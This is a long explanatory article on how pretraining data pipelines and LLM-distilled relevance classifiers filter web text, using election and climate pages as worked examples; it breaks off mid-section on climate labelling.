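# Language-model relevance filters for pretraining data, and what filters on topics such as elections or climate remove

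## What a topical filter is and where it acts on a pretraining corpus

A topical filter, or relevance filter, is a classifier that identifies whether a document concerns a stated topic, regardless of its quality or opinion. Developers and researchers run these filters over pretraining corpora, the text on which a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). These corpora often contain trillions of tokens. The topic can be as broad as politics or as narrow as voting procedure in one country. In newer filters, a large language model labels a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels then labels the rest using less compute.

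Most pretraining text comes from the web. Some of the largest companies crawl it themselves, and almost everyone else who discloses a source uses Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit whose public archive of web pages goes back to 2008. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* traces more than 80% of the training tokens of GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to this archive. Common Crawl stresses that the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it, though people often describe it as a copy of the internet. Developers cut the archive down before training on it, and most of the cutting has nothing to do with topic.

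### From web page to corpus

Suppose a county election office posts a page of polling hours with a heading, two sentences on who may vote, and a table of precincts, addresses and opening times. A crawler first has to collect the page. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, and that this makes it hard to judge how well the archive covers any one site. A page that the county edits once per election may therefore appear in some crawls and not others.

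The next step is text extraction, in which a program called an extractor strips menus, advertisements and styling from the archived HTML to leave plain text. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three popular extractors on the same crawl data and applied identical filtering afterwards. Of all the pages that survived, 61% survived under only one extractor. The differences are especially large for tables. The extractor jusText generally drops them, trafilatura reformats them but can lose the contents of cells, and resiliparse keeps the text but sometimes merges columns. Our polling notice could therefore lose its hours before it reaches the corpus, even if its heading survives.

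*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full public account of the steps after extraction. It describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with their training data and code. The team started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, and published the number of documents left after each step.

| Point in the pipeline | Web documents left (billions) |
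|---|---|
| After text extraction | 252.6 |
| After heuristic rules and language identification | 38.7 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 |

Heuristic rules, which are simple tests of a text's form, remove the most documents. The team reports that 15.1% of documents remain after these rules and the language check, though dividing the two totals gives 15.3%. Rules on length removed about 40% of the starting pool, rules on symbols and letters another 22%, and rules on internal repetition 12.5%. A further step edits pages line by line and deletes lines with too many numerals, which could include a row of opening times. Near the end, a rule drops any page with fewer than five sentences, which would exclude the county's two-sentence notice.

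Rules that filter pages by their formatting are common. The pipeline behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, drops pages with too many bulleted lines, too many lines without closing punctuation, or too many line breaks for the number of words. Developers write such rules to remove shopping carts, error messages and spam, but short official notices are formatted in much the same way.

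Language identification would remove a Spanish version of the notice from an English corpus, if no earlier step had already done so. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, this step removes only 2.4% of the starting pool, even though *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that only roughly 40% of Common Crawl documents pass the same English threshold. This is probably because Ettinger and colleagues ran the language classifier, which is slow, after most of the heuristic rules, which had presumably already removed most of the non-English pages. A count by step assigns each removed page to the first rule that caught it, though later rules might have removed it too. Funnels from different teams are hard to compare for the same reason. In *CuraWeb* (2026), for example, the removal of exact copies comes early and reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

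Deduplication in Olmo 3 removed about 26 billion exact copies, which costs the corpus no information. Near-copies are a different matter. The team looked for pages whose short word sequences overlap by about 80% or more, and from each cluster kept only the page with the latest crawl date. If the county reuses its template at every election and changes the date and a few addresses, the older notices may well disappear and leave the newest. (The search ran separately on 32 portions of the corpus, so some near-copies will have escaped it.)

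A page's subject first affects filtering at this point, when 9.7 billion documents remain. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and ranked the pages within each topic by a quality score. The score came from a classifier trained to favour text resembling conversations with chat assistants and plain-language answers to questions. The team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of every topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. They also chose the topic proportions to suit benchmark performance, which greatly raised the share of science and software. The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about 1.2% of the number at the start.

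If a corpus contains few polling notices, that is weak evidence that anyone filtered out election content. Extraction, a sentence-count rule or a quality cut-off could also have removed the notices.

### Relevance, quality and harm

Pipelines like this one use three kinds of filter. A relevance filter tests whether a page is about a given topic, such as elections. A quality filter tests whether a page is good training text, without specifying a topic. A harm filter, which may be a classifier or just a word list, tests whether a page is toxic, sexual, dangerous or otherwise unwanted. The polling notice is relevant to elections and harmless, but would probably score poorly on a quality filter. A page of abuse against a candidate is just as relevant but would fail a harm filter.

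Published research makes similar distinctions. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists domain-specific filtering, quality filtering and the removal of toxic content as separate steps, though it notes that the first two use similar methods. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) defines quality as similarity to sources known to be good, and toxic text as text that is profane, explicit, insulting or threatening. *DataComp-LM* (2024) separates quality filtering, which is meant to improve the model's performance, from the removal of toxic, private or copyrighted text, which developers do for other reasons.

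These filters differ in purpose, but their effects overlap. A filter that defines "good" as similarity to a set of examples is also influenced by the examples' subjects. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, tested this with FineWeb-Edu, a quality filter that scores pages for educational value. They copied only the proportions of topics and formats that the filter produces, without using its scores to choose individual pages, and still obtained up to 84% of its benchmark gain. Much of the filter's effect therefore comes from changing what the corpus is about.

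### Selecting, excluding and counting

A relevance filter by itself only attaches a label. What happens to the corpus depends on what the developer does with the labelled pages.

A classifier can be used to keep documents on its topic and drop everything else, which makes it a selection filter. FineMath's makers, for example, selected pages of educational mathematics from Common Crawl. FineMath supplied 21.4 million documents to Olmo 3's data pool, which also contained 9.67 billion ordinary web pages.

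With an exclusion filter, the developer instead drops the flagged pages and keeps the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on hazardous science. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their list of blocked terms removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a keyword filter for text about AI that was also designed to remove too much and flagged 9.30%. The paper concedes that such a blunt filter is probably unsuitable for production models.

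The third use is to count what a corpus contains. Wettig and colleagues, for example, labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format. Common Crawl now distributes labels for subjects such as medicine and education, from IBM's GneissWeb project, alongside its archive. Counting removes nothing, but it can lead to removal later, as when the Olmo 3 team used topic labels to decide how much of each subject to include.

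What a filter removes therefore depends on whether it is used for selection or exclusion. A selection filter removes everything it doesn't recognise as on topic. For a narrow topic, that is nearly the whole corpus, including relevant pages that the classifier missed. A selection filter for climate might remove an insurer's report on flood losses that never mentions climate change. An exclusion filter removes pages on the topic and pages that resemble them. An exclusion filter for climate might remove an article on the "investment climate" in Brazil but keep the insurer's report.

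*Deep Ignorance* gives some idea of how large the resemblance problem can be. In a later phase of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. When the researchers had a second classifier review those documents, it passed nearly half of them as acceptable, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%.

### Precision, recall, threshold and base rate

A relevance filter's precision is the share of the documents it flags that concern the topic. Its recall is the share of all documents on the topic that it flags. Most classifiers give each document a score and flag those that score above a threshold. The base rate is the share of the unfiltered corpus that concerns the topic.

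Take an invented corpus of 1,000 pages, 50 of them about elections, so that the base rate is 5%. A filter flags 60 pages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| About elections | 40 | 10 |
| About something else | 20 | 930 |

Precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If the developer raises the threshold, the filter might flag only 30 pages, all of them about elections. Precision would then rise to 100% and recall would drop to 60%.

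With the original threshold, a developer selecting election text gets 60 pages, a third of them irrelevant, and misses ten relevant ones. A developer excluding election text discards 20 unrelated pages and still trains on ten about elections. The classifier makes the same mistakes in both cases, but their consequences differ, which is why people who build exclusion filters tend to favour recall and accept poor precision. The base rate matters because false alarms come from off-topic pages, and the rarer the topic, the more off-topic pages there are for each relevant one.

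Ettinger and colleagues tested their topic classifier on 20,000 held-out documents. For "Politics" it reached a precision of 0.786 and a recall of 0.790. About one in five pages it labeled political had a different reference label, and it missed about one in five political pages. On that sample, the two errors nearly cancel in a count of political pages, but using the classifier to exclude politics would remove the wrongly labeled pages and leave the missed ones in the corpus.

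### Why the removed text is hard to see

Outsiders can seldom check how a developer filtered its corpus. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared the documentation of 41 model releases with a fixed list of disclosure criteria. Of the 27 releases that offer downloadable weights but little access to data or code, six met the criterion for describing processing techniques, and none met the criterion for reporting the make-up of the corpus by domain. Only three of the 14 more open releases met the domain criterion. The criteria are strict, and a developer can fail one despite partial disclosure. Still, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) similarly concludes that most developers publish neither the scripts nor the results of their harm filters. Google's Gemini team, for instance, reported "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies".

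Developers who publish their pretraining data usually release the documents they kept. They rarely release the removed set, meaning the documents a filter dropped, and sometimes it no longer exists. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, notes that the team did not keep the original raw data. Hugging Face's multilingual dataset *fineweb-2* is an exception that does include removed documents, in separate folders for individual languages. For Olmo 3, an outsider could in principle rebuild the removed set from the public crawl and the released code. The heuristic and language steps cost the Olmo 3 team about $11,300.

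## How a language model's judgments are turned into a web-scale filter

A developer can find election pages by having a large language model compare each page with a written definition of the topic. Flagging every page that uses enough words from a list, such as "ballot" and "candidate", is faster, but it would flag job advertisements that mention candidates and miss a page of polling hours that uses none of the listed words. Running the large model on billions of pages costs too much, so the developer uses it only as a teacher, to train a small classifier called the student.

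The developers usually start by writing a definition and putting it in a prompt, which the teacher uses to label a sample of pages. They train the student on most of these labels and test it on the rest. Then they choose a threshold and run the student on the whole corpus. They often return to an earlier step, for instance when they read the teacher's labels and realise that the definition was unclear.

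### Writing the definition and the prompt

Wettig and colleagues describe these steps in detail for their system, WebOrganizer. It gives every page two labels, a topic such as "Politics" and a format such as "News Article" or "Tutorial", each from its own list of 24. The researchers drafted broad definitions of the labels, starting from existing schemes that included the web directory curlie.org, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's categories. They had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large Meta model with 405 billion parameters, apply the definitions to sample pages. They then read the results, revised the definitions and tried again.

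The researchers merged comment sections and discussion forums because the model often could not clearly classify a page as one or the other. To keep categories from becoming too small, they also put mathematics into "Science & Technology", and mining, farming, manufacturing and utilities into "Industrial". Merging makes the labels more dependable, but the labels can no longer identify narrower subjects. WebOrganizer has no category for elections or for climate. "Politics" covers campaigns, legislation, geopolitics, protests and social issues, while environmental science belongs to "Science & Technology" and taxes to "Finance & Business". An article on a proposed carbon tax could reasonably go into any of the three, and the prompt instructs the model to pick the most prominent topic.

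The researchers also had an algorithm group pages with similar text into 24 clusters, without using any definitions. The clusters followed topic much more closely than format. Normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for identical ones, was about 0.46 between clusters and topics and 0.13 between clusters and formats. But the clusters come without descriptions, and there may not be one that matches the topic a developer has in mind.

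The final prompt contains the page's URL, up to 50,000 characters of its text, the 24 definitions and five worked examples. Each example is a page that could fit several categories, with an explanation of the right choice. The definitions are labelled A to X, and their order is randomised for each page because language models tend to favour options in particular positions. The instructions warn against shortcuts such as matching words on the page to words in a definition. The model must begin its answer with a letter.

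### Training the student on soft labels

Wettig and colleagues record the probability that the model assigns to each of the 24 letters, and not only the letter it would choose. Suppose that for the carbon tax article these are 0.6 for "Politics", 0.3 for "Science & Technology" and 0.1 for "Finance & Business". A hard label would record "Politics" and discard the rest. A soft label keeps all the probabilities, and training on them is called soft-label distillation. In its usual form, it adjusts the student to reduce the quantity

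L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for category i and qᵢ is the student's. If the student also gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, L is about 0.90, the lowest value possible for this page. If the student gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, L rises to about 1.85. With a hard label the preference would reverse, with a value of 0.51 for the hesitant student and 0.02 for the confident one. Soft labels therefore train the student to be unsure where the teacher is unsure. That helps when a developer later sets a threshold, since borderline pages are more likely to get middling scores.

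Wettig and colleagues built the student from an existing 140-million-parameter model that converts text into lists of numbers. They trained it in two rounds. The first used a million pages labelled by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that takes much less computing power to run. For the second, the 405-billion-parameter model labelled 100,000 pages. The researchers used 80,000 of these for training and kept 20,000 for testing. They repeated the process to get one student for topics and another for formats.

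The first round of training shows the student a wide range of pages, and the second corrects it with better labels. Compared with training on the 80,000 better labels alone, using both rounds raised average agreement with the large teacher on topics from 91.8% to 93.5%. Agreement rose more in the weakest categories, from 84.3% to 87.1% for the worst topic and from 74.1% to 80.5% for the worst format. A high average can hide low agreement on a single topic, which matters to anyone filtering for that topic.

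In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Doctolib, which runs a medical booking service, used the same method on French medical text. An off-the-shelf classifier first picked out health pages, which made up 5.2% of their largest web source. The team then trained a student model to sort these pages into 15 kinds, such as clinical guidelines and commercial promotion. Training on a million labels from a smaller teacher model gave an F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.69, and adding 90,000 labels from a larger teacher raised it to 0.74. With 490,000 labels from the larger teacher, F1 was 0.75 when the student had first trained on the smaller teacher's labels and 0.74 when it had not. The smaller teacher's labels seem to add little once a developer has several hundred thousand from the larger one.

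### What it would cost to run the teacher on everything

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a paper from the company Essential AI, gives the best figures on the computing time needed to label a web-scale dataset. Its dataset contains 23.6 billion Common Crawl documents, or about 24 trillion tokens. The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, has 32 billion parameters and labelled 1.4 documents per second on one graphics processor (GPU). At that rate the whole dataset would have taken about 4.7 million GPU-hours, or more than a year on the 512 GPUs the company used. The student, with half a billion parameters, labelled 70 documents per second on each GPU and finished in about a week, using roughly 90,000 GPU-hours.

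Little of this speed-up came from the student's smaller size. With the teacher's prompt and answer style, the student was only 3.6 times faster. The teacher wrote an average of 791 tokens per document. Essential AI cut this to 51 by training the student to output only the labels in a compact form, which made it another ten times faster. The company also dropped the prompt of about 2,100 tokens, which the student no longer needed because it had learned the categories in training. This made it a further 1.4 times faster. Giving the large model the same short format with no prompt would have made it 4.5 times faster, but the job would still have taken about a million GPU-hours.

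The choice of teacher involves a similar trade-off. Essential AI compared candidates with two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose labels served as the reference. It measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of pages but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.80 on average but was slow. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.74, while a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.70. A larger teacher model isn't always better, so it makes sense to test several on the actual definitions before labelling a large sample.

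### Labelling once and querying later

WebOrganizer's categories served mainly to rebalance a corpus. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* labels every document and leaves the filtering to its users. The labels fall into 12 categories, covering subject, type of page, difficulty, quality and faults in text extraction. A document can have a second label in any category where two fit. The subject labels are numerical codes from a public-domain relative of the Dewey Decimal System. For example, 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A researcher who wants a chemistry corpus can write a database query that selects the chemistry code, excludes advertisements and keeps pages that contain some reasoning. Essential AI says such a query takes under 15 minutes to write.

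To estimate how many relevant pages a query would find, the company listed 42 sites where people judged at least 90% of the content to be mathematics, including MathOverflow, ProofWiki and the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. A sample of 104.6 million documents contained 16,199 pages from these sites. The company then compared the code for mathematics with fastText, a type of classifier that needs very little computation and averages numerical representations of a page's words and short phrases.

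| Filter for mathematics | Vetted pages found | Share of sample kept |
|---|---|---|
| Subject code, assigned by the teacher | 98.0% | 0.50% |
| Subject code, assigned by the student | 97.6% | 0.52% |
| fastText, threshold 0.5 | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| fastText, threshold 0.1 | 98.5% | 47.9% |

The fastText classifier had to keep nearly half the sample to match the subject code's recall. The student's result comes from a new sample of 102.6 million documents because part of the first sample was used to train it.

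The comparison makes the subject codes look somewhat better than they are. Essential AI describes its fastText classifier as a simple baseline, and other teams have improved such classifiers by retraining them repeatedly on newly found pages. Sites devoted to mathematics are also easy to recognise. The test doesn't measure recall for mathematics on other sites, such as a statistics lesson on a school's website, and it provides little information about precision. The code selected about 523,000 documents from the first sample. Only about 3% of these were vetted pages, and the test doesn't show whether the other 97% are mathematics. A similar test for elections, using the websites of electoral commissions, would leave out most news stories and local notices.

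Anyone who uses ready-made labels accepts someone else's definitions. When Essential AI labelled FineMath 3+, a version of the FineMath mathematics dataset, only 61.9% of documents received the mathematics code as a first or second label. Others were labelled as physics or economics. FineMath's makers wanted text that teaches mathematical reasoning, which a physics problem can do. In tests, models trained on FineMath scored higher on arithmetic word problems than models trained on either of the mathematics sets that Essential AI selected with its labels. However, the company's selections for programming, medicine and science did better overall than the datasets it compared them with.

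Narrower codes are also less reliable. On a random sample, kappa between the student and the reference models was 0.88 for the first digit of the subject code, 0.81 for the first two and 0.63 for all three. Selecting a topic as specific as voting procedure would require either a narrow, less reliable code or a further filter.

### Choosing a threshold

The two fastText rows in the table come from one classifier at two thresholds and show how much the threshold affects the results. Developers can choose a threshold by measuring precision and recall on labelled pages kept out of training. They can also train small models on the text each threshold selects and compare how well the models perform.

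Huang and colleagues took the second approach. They measured how dense each health page was in medical language, as the share of its characters that were in medical terms. They then trained models on pages above different thresholds, using the same amount of computation for each, and tested them on seven French medical tasks. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, the model trained on unfiltered health pages scored 45. A threshold of 0.1 raised the score to 78, and a threshold of 0.2 gave 71. The stricter threshold reduced the text from 2.5 billion words to 762 million, so the model saw the same pages more often. The margins of error overlap, so the lower threshold may not be better, but there is no sign that the stricter one improved on it.

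This method suits a selection filter, where the developer wants the most useful text. For an exclusion filter, the developer needs to know how many on-topic pages remain among the unflagged ones, and a random sample may contain hardly any. *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a similar problem in testing a detector for scanned pages on which the text-recognition software had got stuck repeating itself. Reflection added extra pages that were likely to be faulty to the test set, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection. The test set then contained enough faults to measure recall, and the weighted results still described the whole corpus. The same sampling and weighting would work for a rare topic.

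### Cascades of classifiers

A student model that processes a whole corpus must use little compute per page, which limits its accuracy. Developers can get around this limit with a cascade. A fast classifier first discards only the pages that look clearly irrelevant, then a slower, more accurate one classifies the rest.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a November 2026 report from the Russian company Yandex, gives a detailed example. Yandex wanted more pages rich in factual knowledge after finding that many useful ones had never reached its corpus. Factual knowledge is a broader target than a topic, but the method is the same. A large model labelled several hundred thousand documents, and the team trained two student models on the labels, one with half a billion parameters and one with eight billion. Their classification scores were similar, which would normally be a reason to use the smaller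 one, since it takes less compute to run.

However, the two students ranked documents quite differently, especially those that the larger student scored above 0.8. When the team added those documents to the training data, it saw the most consistent gains on its tests of factual knowledge. It concluded that the smaller student was rejecting valuable text. A single validation score treats all errors alike, so two classifiers can have the same score but disagree about the most valuable pages.

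Running the larger student on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Yandex instead built a cascade in which the larger student processes only about 5% of the corpus. The company reports that the cascade keeps about 95% of relevant documents and uses less than a tenth of the computation. If the 95% was measured against the large model's labels, as seems likely, it doesn't account for relevant pages that the large model missed.

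Each stage of a cascade can lose relevant pages. If the first stage keeps 98% of them and the second keeps 97% of the remainder, about 95% survive. A later stage can remove irrelevant pages that an earlier one let through, but it can't recover relevant pages that were discarded, so early stages need high recall and can have poor precision. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes an early filter for mathematics, with 180 million parameters, that was fast and very precise but discarded too many useful pages. The team replaced it with a high-recall classifier of half a billion parameters, followed by one of eight billion. The new pair selected 177 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with 59 billion and 37 billion in two public collections, though those had different sources and standards.

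The same team also made the opposite mistake with a broad classifier for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which selected several trillion tokens. Training on them improved results on engineering tests but worsened results elsewhere, probably because so much of the text was irrelevant. After further filters reduced the collection to several hundred billion tokens, small training runs showed gains in mathematics as well as engineering.

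Cascades can also be used to remove unwanted pages. *Deep Ignorance* used a classifier to review the pages that a blocklist had flagged. In this design, a page that the first stage misses stays in the corpus.

### Separate filters for separate subjects

Relevance classifiers can also determine which other filters a page has to pass. Reflection used them this way for Beam, a model with about 501 billion parameters and downloadable weights. According to *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT*, published in November 2026, the team began with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. Most pipelines next apply general rules about length, symbols and repetition. Reflection found that the usual versions of these rules removed a lot of good technical text, so it sorted pages by subject first.

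Three small classifiers scored each page for mathematics, programming and STEM, in that order, and the page went to the first subject for which its score exceeded the threshold. To improve these classifiers, the team trained them further on pages where their classifications differed from a large language model's. Pages that did not exceed the threshold for any subject went into an English or a non-English group. Each of the five groups had its own rules and, except for mathematics, its own quality classifier.

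| Group | Tokens after removal of near-copies (trillions) | Removed by rules | Removed with the help of a quality classifier | Tokens left (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.552 | 45.1% | not used | 0.303 |
| Programming | 1.167 | 17.9% | 52.2% | 0.458 |
| STEM | 3.992 | 15.4% | 32.1% | 2.291 |
| Other English pages | 46.956 | 68.3% | 55.0% | 6.691 |

To choose the rules, the team had a language model rate several thousand pages from each group on a scale from 0 to 4. It then calculated the efficiency of each possible rule:

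efficiency = (average rating of the text kept − average rating of all the text) / share of tokens removed

A rule that removes 20% of tokens and raises the average rating from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 1.5, while removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The team read samples of what each promising rule would remove before adopting it, and sometimes rejected the most efficient one.

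Reflection also applied the usual general rules to the technical web text in its final corpus. They would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each technical subject, about 1.8 trillion in all. The test shows that general rules can remove most of the text on a subject without referring to the subject, but it can't settle which set of rules is better, because it covers only text that Reflection had already decided to keep. Election notices would have gone into the large English group, where the rules removed more than two-thirds of the text. A developer who wanted to keep the notices could add an election classifier at the start and apply a more lenient length rule to the pages it found.

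### Where errors enter

Errors in the teacher's labels limit how accurate the student can be. Wettig and colleagues ran their large teacher twice, changing the order of the categories and examples, and the two sets of labels agreed on 98% of pages for topic and 97% for format. These figures, like the 93.5% agreement between student and teacher, cover only pages on which the teacher gave its first choice a probability of at least 75%. For topics, this excludes 14% of pages, which would include the carbon tax article. Agreement on the excluded pages is probably lower.

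Random labeling errors matter less than consistent ones because random errors partly cancel out over many examples. If a teacher regularly labels reports of climate protests as science, the student will reproduce the mistake, and a test against the teacher's labels will count it as correct. Detecting the mistake requires labels from people or another model.

Human labels can also be inconsistent. For *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, six people labelled 1,150 documents in four categories. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and each person agreed more with the language models than with the other people. Kappa between two of the models was 0.81. The models evidently applied the definitions more consistently than the people did, but they may still be consistently wrong in places, since models trained on similar text can share mistakes.

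The student adds errors beyond the teacher's. Wettig and colleagues found that it added 4.4 to 5.1 percentage points of error. The type of student makes a large difference. Reflection trained a fastText classifier and a classifier of its own design on the same quality labels, then measured the chance that each would score a page labelled good higher than a page labelled bad. On ordinary web pages, this was 85% for fastText and 95% for Reflection's own classifier. On deliberately difficult pages, it was 75% and 91%. Errors can also concentrate in particular categories. The medical classifier from Huang and colleagues found 86% of the pages its teacher had labelled as public health but only 54% of those labelled as clinical guidelines.

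Long documents cause errors because classifiers often read only part of them. WebOrganizer's teacher receives up to 50,000 characters, but its student can take only 8,192 tokens, or perhaps 35,000 characters of ordinary English. On the longest pages, the student may have to reproduce a label that depends on text it was not given. The program Huang and colleagues use to find medical terms reads only the middle 512 tokens of each document, both to save computation and to avoid the menus and notices that collect at the beginning and end. That is reasonable for an article on one subject, but the score of a 200-page government report with a single chapter on flood risk would depend on which page fell in the middle.

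Finally, the sample that the teacher labels may not resemble the corpus. WebOrganizer's training pages had already been filtered by general rules and deduplicated, so its published accuracy may not hold for a raw crawl. The mismatch is clearer in the fastText classifier that Essential AI trained to find pages about programming. Its positive examples were documentation from sites that distribute software packages, while the test pages came largely from GitHub and help forums such as Stack Overflow. The classifier found only 25.2% of the test pages, while filtering by subject code found 96.5%, even though both methods kept similar shares of the sample.

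A random sample has a different weakness because it contains few examples of anything rare. If one page in a thousand concerns a topic, 100,000 random pages will include about 100 on it. For its quality classifier, Reflection chose several hundred thousand pages from a pool of 522 million. The sampling method that worked best started with a base of ordinary pages and added pages in rare formats and pages that an earlier classifier had given middling or high scores. Only 22 of Huang and colleagues' 10,000 test pages belonged to their "Other health" category, and their classifier identified none of them.

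## How relevance is defined, with elections and climate as cases

A student classifier can match its teacher's labels almost perfectly and still remove the wrong pages if the developer's definition of the topic is unsuitable. The definition often affects a filter's output more than the student's copying errors do. WebOrganizer's student labeled 6.5% of test pages differently from its teacher, whereas one sensible definition of an election page can select two or three times as much text as another.

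### Eight borderline pages

Suppose a developer wants to keep only web text about elections or climate. A crawl returns the eight invented pages in the table below, and the developer tries three relevance criteria on them.

The narrow criterion accepts pages mainly about how people vote in national or state elections or how officials run them. It also accepts pages mainly about climate change, as long as the page itself connects its content to climate change. The broad criterion accepts any information about a public election, candidate or campaign, and anything on the causes, effects or remedies of climate change, even if the page never names it. The stance-based criterion accepts pages that call for stricter voting rules or for cuts in emissions.

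| Page | Narrow | Broad | Stance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling-place notice with addresses and opening hours for a state election | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Biography of a candidate for state senate, mostly about her medical career | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Blog post that alleges fraud in a governor's election and demands identity checks | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| News report on a school-board race, mostly about reading lessons | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
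| Notice of a shareholders' vote for a company's board | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Report on three dry years and lost harvests that never mentions climate change | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Official rule that limits carbon dioxide from power stations in order to slow warming | Kept | Kept | Unclear |
| Advertisement for heat pumps that urges readers to cut their carbon emissions | Dropped | Kept | Kept |

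The narrow criterion keeps three pages and the broad one keeps seven, even with a classifier that makes no mistakes. The stance-based criterion keeps the advertisement and removes the polling notice. Two careful labellers could disagree about whether the emissions rule meets this criterion, because the rule requires a cut but contains no argument for one. An exclusion filter with the same criteria would reverse these results, so the broad criterion would leave only the shareholders' vote.

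Small changes in wording also affect which pages count as relevant. The broad criterion would include the shareholders' vote if it covered any election, not just public ones, and it would exclude the drought report if it required a page to mention climate change.

### Five ways to define a topic

Developers can define a topic with keywords, a list of sources, example texts, human labels or a prompt. Many combine several of these.

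Keywords have the advantage that anyone can inspect the list. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), a study of political leanings in language models, used keywords to find text about 32 US Supreme Court cases in open pretraining corpora. For *Baze v. Rees*, a case on lethal injection, the terms included "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties. The search returned 206 documents from the Dolma corpus. The researchers then repeatedly left out a fifth of the retrieved documents, and their estimates of political stance remained stable. The estimates therefore don't depend on a few documents, but this test can't detect relevant text that the search missed, such as an article on the death penalty that uses none of the terms.

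A source list accepts everything from chosen publishers, such as electoral commissions. Most of what it accepts will be relevant, but it would miss a newspaper's report on a school-board election or a fraud allegation on a blog. Source lists strongly favour institutional text because developers tend to list organisations they regard as authoritative.

Developers can also collect example texts and accept pages that resemble them. They don't have to write down where the topic ends, but the style of the examples becomes part of the definition. If the examples are election laws and official reports, a forum discussion about an election may score too low to pass.

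People can label a sample of texts according to written rules, and a classifier can then be trained on their labels. The classifier can learn distinctions that are hard to express as a list of terms. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) argues for training a separate classifier on judgments about each topic, because what counts as relevant varies greatly between topics and between the people who judge it. The paper is about evaluating search engines, where a topic is usually a single query. The same variation is a problem for corpus filters, because a classifier trained on one person's labels learns that person's idea of the topic.

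Asking a language model whether a document is substantively about a topic is a stricter test of relevance than matching keywords. *When LLMs Disagree* (Ingram, Banerjee and Fox, 2025) applied this test to about 46,600 abstracts of research papers that keyword queries had matched to the UN's goals on poverty, health and clean energy. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were asked whether each abstract made a substantive contribution to the goal, directly or indirectly. They agreed on rejecting 10.8% of the abstracts and disagreed on another 16.4%, so each model rejected between about a tenth and just over a quarter of the keyword matches.

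Llama and Qwen agreed in 83.6% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47 because both accepted most abstracts. The energy abstracts that only Llama accepted used words such as "fusion" and "grid" more often, while those that only Qwen accepted had more battery chemistry. Two developers using the same prompt with different models could therefore build noticeably different energy corpora. Larger models, like those developers now use as teachers, may agree more often.

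The prompt accepted contributions such as empirical results, policy frameworks and theoretical insights. That makes sense for research abstracts, but on the web it would favour formal analysis over texts such as polling notices, which are plainly about elections but contain no such contributions.

### How people labelled climate sentences

*CLIMATEXT* (Varini, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to write down what counts as climate text. It collected sentences from Wikipedia, US companies' annual filings and lists of climate claims on the web. Four people labelled test sentences from Wikipedia and the filings using a shared set of rules.

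Under these rules, a sentence has to be about climate change, not just nature or the environment. The fact that methane raises temperatures counts, but its chemical formula, CH4, doesn't. A sentence about new rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts only if it links them to carbon dioxide emissions. Pollution and acid rain are off topic. The drought report in the table would fail because it describes a few dry years without any longer-term change.

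Definitions of climate relevance differ between datasets. *Climate-Eval* (2025), a collection of tests for climate language models, includes a set of *Guardian* articles in which "pollution and waste" and biodiversity are climate categories. An article on plastic litter could therefore be a positive example in one dataset and a negative one in another.

Many sentences were hard to label because they concern climate change without naming it. One mentions a 2015 conference at Le Bourget, near Paris. Labellers who know that this was the UN climate summit will label the sentence as climate text, and the rules allowed the others to do a quick web search. A classifier has only the sentence and what it learned in training. Another example, "Polar bear numbers are increasing", could come from a wildlife report or from an argument that climate change is harmless.

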